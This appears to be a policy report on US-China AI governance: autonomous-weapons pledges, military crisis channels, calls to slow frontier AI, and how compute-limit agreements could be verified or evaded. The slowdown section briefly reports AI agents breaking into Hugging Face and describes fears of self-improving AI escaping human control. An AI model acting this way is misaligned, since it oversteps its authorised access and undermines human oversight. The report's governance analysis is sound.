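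Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. It is still only a plan, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives 1 October 2027 as the deadline for preparing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo set nearer deadlines on 30 November, ten days after Bessent's interview. A command for autonomous weapons doesn't violate the pledge, but its staff will have good reason to prefer a loose interpretation of it.

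### What is known about China's plans

China has no known public equivalent of the American directive. Its position comes mostly from its diplomats, who told a UN meeting in 2018 that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper, they described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal ones that operate without human control for their whole mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and teach themselves to do things people did not expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and the description would not cover a drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off.

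The People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects AI to change warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was coming, and Liao says the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies do. However, when Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024, he found many worries among specialists about unreliable data and about commanders trusting AI too much.

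The Chinese Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army is one reason to expect it to be cautious about giving military decisions to AI. The same insistence could also make it less cautious, because a leadership that distrusts its generals, many of whom Xi has removed, might prefer a machine that follows its program. Too little information is public to tell which effect is stronger.

Neither country's published policy forbids a weapon that chooses its own targets. Outsiders know much more about the American rules, but those rules aren't necessarily stricter. Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the Americans have trouble with the basic terms. A definition that both armed forces accept would therefore take a lot of work.

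### Why neither side can check the other

A drone that needs an officer's approval to strike can look identical to one that doesn't, because the difference may be a single software setting, which an operator could change after an inspection. Records of who approved each strike would be better evidence, but the armed forces store them on their own computers, where officers can edit or withhold them.

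Watching how weapons behave in battle also reveals little about whether humans control them, and this evidence would come only after a war had started. If 500 drones changed course within a second, an observer could be fairly sure that nobody had approved each change individually, but a commander might have approved all the possible targets the day before.

Secrecy makes this harder. The latest public version of the American targeting doctrine dates from 2018. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department would not say whether any particular weapon had gone through the directive's review. Nuclear procedures are even more sensitive, because an enemy who knew who had to approve a launch would know whom to kill or deceive first.

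### Why the pledges may still be worth having

A government can keep an unverified promise because it already wants to do what it promised. In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. They didn't agree to any inspections, but both countries withdrew most of the weapons because both wanted fewer of them in a collapsing Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections either, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale because its generals still wanted biological weapons.

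The nuclear pledge resembles the bargain of 1991. A country whose submarines can strike back after an attack gains little from a machine that launches a few minutes sooner, and a false alarm could lead to the country's destruction. Countries that fear losing their weapons in a first strike are more tempted to automate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation even if its leaders were dead, but by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision to launch. China's growing arsenal, which the Pentagon expects to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030, should reduce its temptation to automate, though AI that could find submarines would increase it again.

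The Shenzhen pledge is closer to the 1972 convention, because in an ordinary battle the side that automates first may win. The pledge could still do some good within each country. An officer who thinks a system is too autonomous could cite the president's promise to argue against it, and lawyers could write that promise into the rules for new weapons. But they would need a written text, because a remark on television gives them very little to cite.

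A vague pledge can also do harm if politicians treat it as a solution. The safest course for each government would be to plan as though the other might break the pledge, while using it to start discussing definitions. They could begin with weapons that neither would want to operate without human control, such as those aimed at the other's nuclear command.

### The militaries' crisis working group

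If a drone made a mistake near Taiwan, the two armed forces would need to talk quickly. Their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, for the first time since the two governments agreed in September to finish preparing a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls the November meeting the group's first, but Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) counts it as the fourth. The Global Times count is right, since an official release on Defense-Aerospace describes a first meeting by video in October 2020.

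Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international cooperation led the Chinese. The Pentagon said they discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information promptly, but gave no details of any agreement. China's Defence Ministry said they talked about avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. The reported accounts do not mention AI. No memorandum had appeared by early December.

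The memorandum could help even if it never mentioned AI, because a wrong order would require the same first telephone call whether it came from a machine or a captain. Its value depends mostly on whether the PLA would answer. Wang's office handles relations with foreign armed forces, but the officers who would manage a crisis work in the joint staff and the regional commands, both of which sent representatives in 2020.

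AI does create one new problem for the two militaries' rules on safe encounters between ships and aircraft, which they reviewed in Shanghai later in November under a separate maritime agreement. Those rules rely heavily on crews talking by radio, which doesn't work if one aircraft has no crew and has lost contact with its base. The memorandum could close this gap by naming a duty officer on each side who can identify an uncrewed aircraft and order it to turn back.

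## Whether agreed limits on AI could be checked

Washington and Beijing could check a limit on the largest training runs, but with today's tools they would have to let inspectors into each other's data centres, which neither has offered to do. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 high-end chips for three months, and that many chips are hard to hide. The limit would become harder to check every year, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. A more modest agreement, such as one to exchange lists of the largest data centres, would need no new technology.

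### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

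The companies want outside checks because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast after the break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had already said that a real slowdown would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control.

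In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a pace, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research before models become dangerously capable. He does not want to halt training, and in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

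Trump rejected the idea within two days, calling it a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He also called it "a hoax" in a phone call to Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hinder newer competitors. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes Sacks's advice to companies frightened by their own unreleased models: "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks is right that a company can hold back its own model, but the signatories want to solve the problem that it can't hold back a competitor's.

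Beijing objected too, but mostly to Amodei's demand to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China and his claim that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", both of which he had combined with his appeal for cooperation. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither reply addressed whether China would accept a slower pace if the United States did the same.

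China had good reason to dislike the offer, because a slower pace combined with chip controls could keep it in second place. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suggests that the two sides start instead from what both stand to lose, as in the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Amodei may need his harsh language to persuade Americans that he isn't naive about China, but it makes his third step harder.

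### The size of a forbidden run

Suppose the two countries ban any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The number of chips such a run needs is

chips = total operations / (operations per second × share of top speed × seconds)

A chip like Nvidia's H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. A run of 90 days lasts 7.8 million seconds, so

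10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips

At $30,000 each, these chips would cost roughly $1 billion. With cooling and other equipment, they would need about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use. Their number would also be more than 40 times the November rule's limit on rented chips. No university or small company could use this many chips unnoticed, but a government might.

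*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a government's declared computing is what the government claims, and that the government has no undeclared computing elsewhere. A government that wants to cheat will try to evade the weaker check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a forbidden run in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, the government would build a secret one, and the chance of detection would be 30%.

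### What outsiders can find without permission

**Satellite images and power use** can reveal a new building with large cooling units, a substation and heavy power lines. They show the other country where the site is and roughly how much electricity it can use, but not what the chips are doing. This is the easiest method to accept because neither side has to let inspectors in.

A 40-megawatt site is large enough to find if nobody disguises it, but a government could hide the chips in an ordinary data centre or a factory that already uses a lot of power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart point out that the world has tens of thousands of data centres and that AI chips look much like other computers from a distance. They think searching for buildings might work for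 sites with more than 50,000 chips, which would use about 60 megawatts, but they would rather track the chips. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Chip sales records show how much computing power each country has. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory and trace them to their buyers. A register of these chips would reveal which companies and ministries own the most computing power, and governments would probably want to keep military purchases out of it.

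Existing chips are the bigger problem because millions are already in use and nobody has a complete list. Smugglers have moved some through other countries, and a government could under-report what its own factories make. An undercount of a little over 5% of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could leave out enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

### Declared data centres and inspections

The two governments could also declare their data centres, listing the chips at each site and what they have been used for. Declarations alone would not expose violations, but they would make a hidden site or a false entry a clear breach. They would also reveal to a rival how much computing power the country has and how it uses it.

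Inspectors could then account for chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour. The forbidden run needs about 69 million of them. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so its operator has to prove that at least 147 million, or 68%, were used for permitted work, which leaves too few for the forbidden run. A country with more chips needs more precise accounting. Ten such sites have 2.16 billion chip-hours between them, and if they can work together, their operators have to account for almost 97%.

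**Inspections** show whether the declared chips are there, and they don't require counting every chip. If a government had secretly removed 5% of a site's chips, a check of 60 randomly chosen positions would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The government could return the chips before each visit, so inspectors would also need cameras, seals or surprise visits.

Inspectors visiting a data center would see its layout, cooling and security, and might learn how its chips are connected. They couldn't tell what the chips were computing, and they would miss any site the government had not declared. Scher and Thiergart consider inspections technically possible right away and see getting permission as the main obstacle.

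### Devices that record what chips compute

Monitoring devices could show what the chips in a data centre are doing. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds. Security features inside a chip could keep a record of its work, a tap on the cables could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use to estimate how much computing took place.

A record could still be false, so inspectors would test samples of it. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals, and the device would store a short mathematical fingerprint of each saved version. Inspectors would later pick one interval at random, repeat that part of the training from the saved weights and data, and check whether the result matches the next fingerprint. It wouldn't match if the developer had secretly trained a different model.

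The inspectors need the weights and the data to repeat the work, but the developer wants to protect both. They would therefore have to repeat it in a small computing cluster that both countries trust, and only the verdict could leave the building. No such cluster exists, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

Chips could also prove roughly where they are. A server sends a chip a coded message, times the reply, and checks that it was made with the chip's secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could defeat this by extracting the key and putting it in another computer where the chip is supposed to be. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key, but it is unclear how well the chip would protect it from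 a determined government.

China would also have to trust monitoring features in chips designed by American companies, even though it has already summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a much simpler product. Washington would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. Separate devices that engineers from both countries have examined are more promising, because they can be far simpler than an AI chip and can work beside chips already in use. However, they could not detect computing done on undeclared chips.

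### People who talk

**Whistleblowers** could reveal any kind of violation, including a secret data centre. Inspectors would learn only what the informant chose to tell them, although that could include far more than the agreement covers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and they also propose staff interviews and ordinary spying.

The chance that an insider would report a secret training run depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose 200 people know. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 18%. A government hiding a run would therefore tell as few people as possible and choose them carefully.

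Relying on staff to report violations would work less well in China than in the United States. An American engineer could go to a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret government project could go to prison for life. American law also punishes people who give defence secrets to a foreign government, so the United States would face a similar problem on a smaller scale. An agreement would need to protect staff who report violations to its inspectors, which China would find especially hard to accept.

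These methods work better together because they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. Even a good chance of getting caught may not deter a government that expects to win lasting power before anyone can punish it, but detection would give the other side time to respond.

### How a limit wears out

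A limit on operations is really meant to limit what AI can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a plausible rate. A country could then hide the same achievement in a smaller and smaller data centre:

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
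| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 13 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 4.5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.5 MW |

Faster chips would reduce the numbers further. By the third year, the site could look like any medium-sized business. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so they might miss such a run entirely.

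Chinese companies have already built capable models using less than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, 1,900 H200 chips could train one of them, Kimi K2.5, in 90 days. GPT-5 also falls below 10²⁶, while Grok 4 is five times above it. A limit at that level would therefore have restricted American companies first, which might make it attractive to Beijing but hard to get accepted in Washington.

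The governments could lower the limit each year, but it would then start to affect ordinary companies and universities, and every reduction would need a new negotiation. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose for MIRI would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. That addresses the cause of the problem, but checking what researchers are working on is much harder than counting chips. Amodei's November proposal for "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement would be similarly hard to check, since it concerns how much of the research AI does.

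**Splitting a training run** among several sites also makes cheating easier. Seven sites with 5,000 chips each could together carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations, and each site would need only about 6 megawatts. A government could also use 8,000 chips and train for a year instead of 90 days, though the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could exchange data freely internally but send out only enough for written answers, not for joint training. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a full set of training corrections takes up 2.8 terabytes. Sending them once at 10 megabytes a second would take more than three days, and ordinary training needs thousands of such exchanges. Engineers can compress the corrections and send them less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin. But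 one group working alone for 90 days could do only about 1/250 of the forbidden training run.

**Compute spent on running models** is the hardest of these problems. When developers train a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task, the chips mostly generate answers, so from outside the training can look much like serving customers. Reasoning models also do better with more compute per question. A country could obey the limit on training and still gain a great deal by improving its models afterwards or running thousands of copies. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that an agreement might eventually have to cover these uses too, and inspectors would then have to monitor every large data centre constantly.

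### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long the main methods would take to prepare. Baker and colleagues give no comparable estimates for most of their methods, but they list what engineers still have to develop.

| Method | Time needed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared data centres | None | Permission |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little | Evidence of how well they work |
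| Register of chips and their owners | Less than a year | A count of the chips already sold |
| Devices added to existing chips | One to two years, plus a year to produce and install them | Designs that both sides trust and can't tamper with |
| New chips with secure monitoring | At least two years, plus more than a year to replace enough old chips | Tested designs and manufacturers willing to use them |

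The estimates date from November 2024. If governments had funded the work then, the added devices might have been ready for use in 2027. But Baker and colleagues still listed the basic components as open problems in July 2025, and a year later "Pacing the Frontier" said the tools did not exist. Most of the estimated wait therefore probably remains.

The studies broadly agree that verification is possible. Scher and Thiergart think governments could check many agreements very soon if they had to, because inspectors with enough access do not need advanced devices. Baker and colleagues, however, warn that a government could probably get around such devices until engineers have developed them much further. Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also concluded in 2025 that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology.

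For the United States and China, the RAND warning matters more. Scher and Thiergart assume the kind of political will the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and neither government shows anything close to that now. Without generous access, the two countries would depend on the devices that are least ready.

A crisis could change this quickly. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* expects that a president will have to decide in a hurry, with whatever tools already exist. That is a strong argument for developing the devices before anyone agrees to a limit, since they can't be installed in an emergency if they haven't been built. They cost little compared with a frontier model.

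### What nuclear inspectors could count

Supporters of AI verification often cite nuclear arms control. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification technology let governments that didn't trust each other cooperate, and recalls Ronald Reagan's motto "Trust, but verify". The comparison is useful, but nuclear inspectors had several advantages over AI inspectors.

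The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. A silo takes many months to build, stays where it is and has one obvious purpose. Neither side could yet count the warheads inside the missiles from space, so the agreement left them out, and both countries soon put several warheads on each missile. Governments that limit only what they can count may shift the competition to things they haven't limited. A limit on AI training could likewise encourage companies to use more compute to run their models.

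Later arms control treaties added on-site inspections. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 warheads and carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a chosen missile while covers hid the warheads' design. The AI equivalent would be a device that confirms the size of a training run without revealing the model, which would be harder to build than a warhead cover.

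Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to missiles or enriched uranium, because they are physical and hard to make. In some ways they are easier to control, since few factories can produce them and they go out of date within years, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years. If inspectors counted every new chip, uncounted older chips would gradually matter less.

The other ingredients of AI have no good nuclear equivalent. Each additional warhead requires more plutonium, but a model can be copied onto a hard drive. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. That amount stays fixed, while the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. Detectors can also pick up uranium's radiation, but a chip gives off the same heat whether it is being used for a prohibited training run or to recommend films.

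AI is also much more useful in civilian life than a missile. Inspectors at a missile base mostly see things the armed forces own, but at a data centre they would be close to the secrets of private companies and their customers. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues consider traditional arms control ill-suited to very capable AI for reasons like these. One of their alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. This would intrude less on ordinary business, but the two uses would be hard to separate because the same model can often serve both.

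### What the two countries could check today

A modest agreement could begin with each government listing every data centre on its territory that has more than 50,000 advanced chips, and updating the list twice a year. The other government could check the list against satellite images, power-grid data and its own intelligence without sending anyone inside. It would probably notice if a large site were missing, though it couldn't confirm the exact number of chips. The list would not slow AI development in either country, but it would give later inspectors a starting point. Even this could take some persuasion. The Soviet Union did not give the United States official figures on its own strategic weapons until the second round of arms limitation talks, in the late 1970s.

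The governments could also announce training runs above 10²⁶ operations in advance, without banning them. The other side couldn't verify every announcement, but a company would raise suspicion if it later released a model far larger than it had declared. This check would work better for American companies, which usually sell access to their strongest models eventually, than for a secret military project. Each government would also learn from the announcements when to expect a rival's next big model, so both might prefer to report only the total number of runs.

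A joint experiment would be easier still, because it would need neither a frontier model nor the newest chips. American and Chinese engineers could set up a small cluster in a third country, run harmless training jobs on it and try to fool each other's monitoring devices. They would learn what to fix from each device that failed. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures and write guidelines for managing very rapid AI progress.

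Nuclear testing provides a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but they argued for years about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. The treaty came into force two years later, with new verification rules. A joint AI experiment would be less sensitive because the participants could choose a model whose weights anyone can already download.

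China would have more reason to accept checks if it gained something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could allow more exports of advanced chips if they could verify how buyers used them. Washington might, for example, license more chips for a Chinese data centre that accepted monitoring devices, and withdraw the licences if the devices detected forbidden work. This would give American chipmakers more sales and Chinese companies more computing power. But only the Chinese data centres would be monitored, so Beijing would probably demand that some American ones install the same devices.
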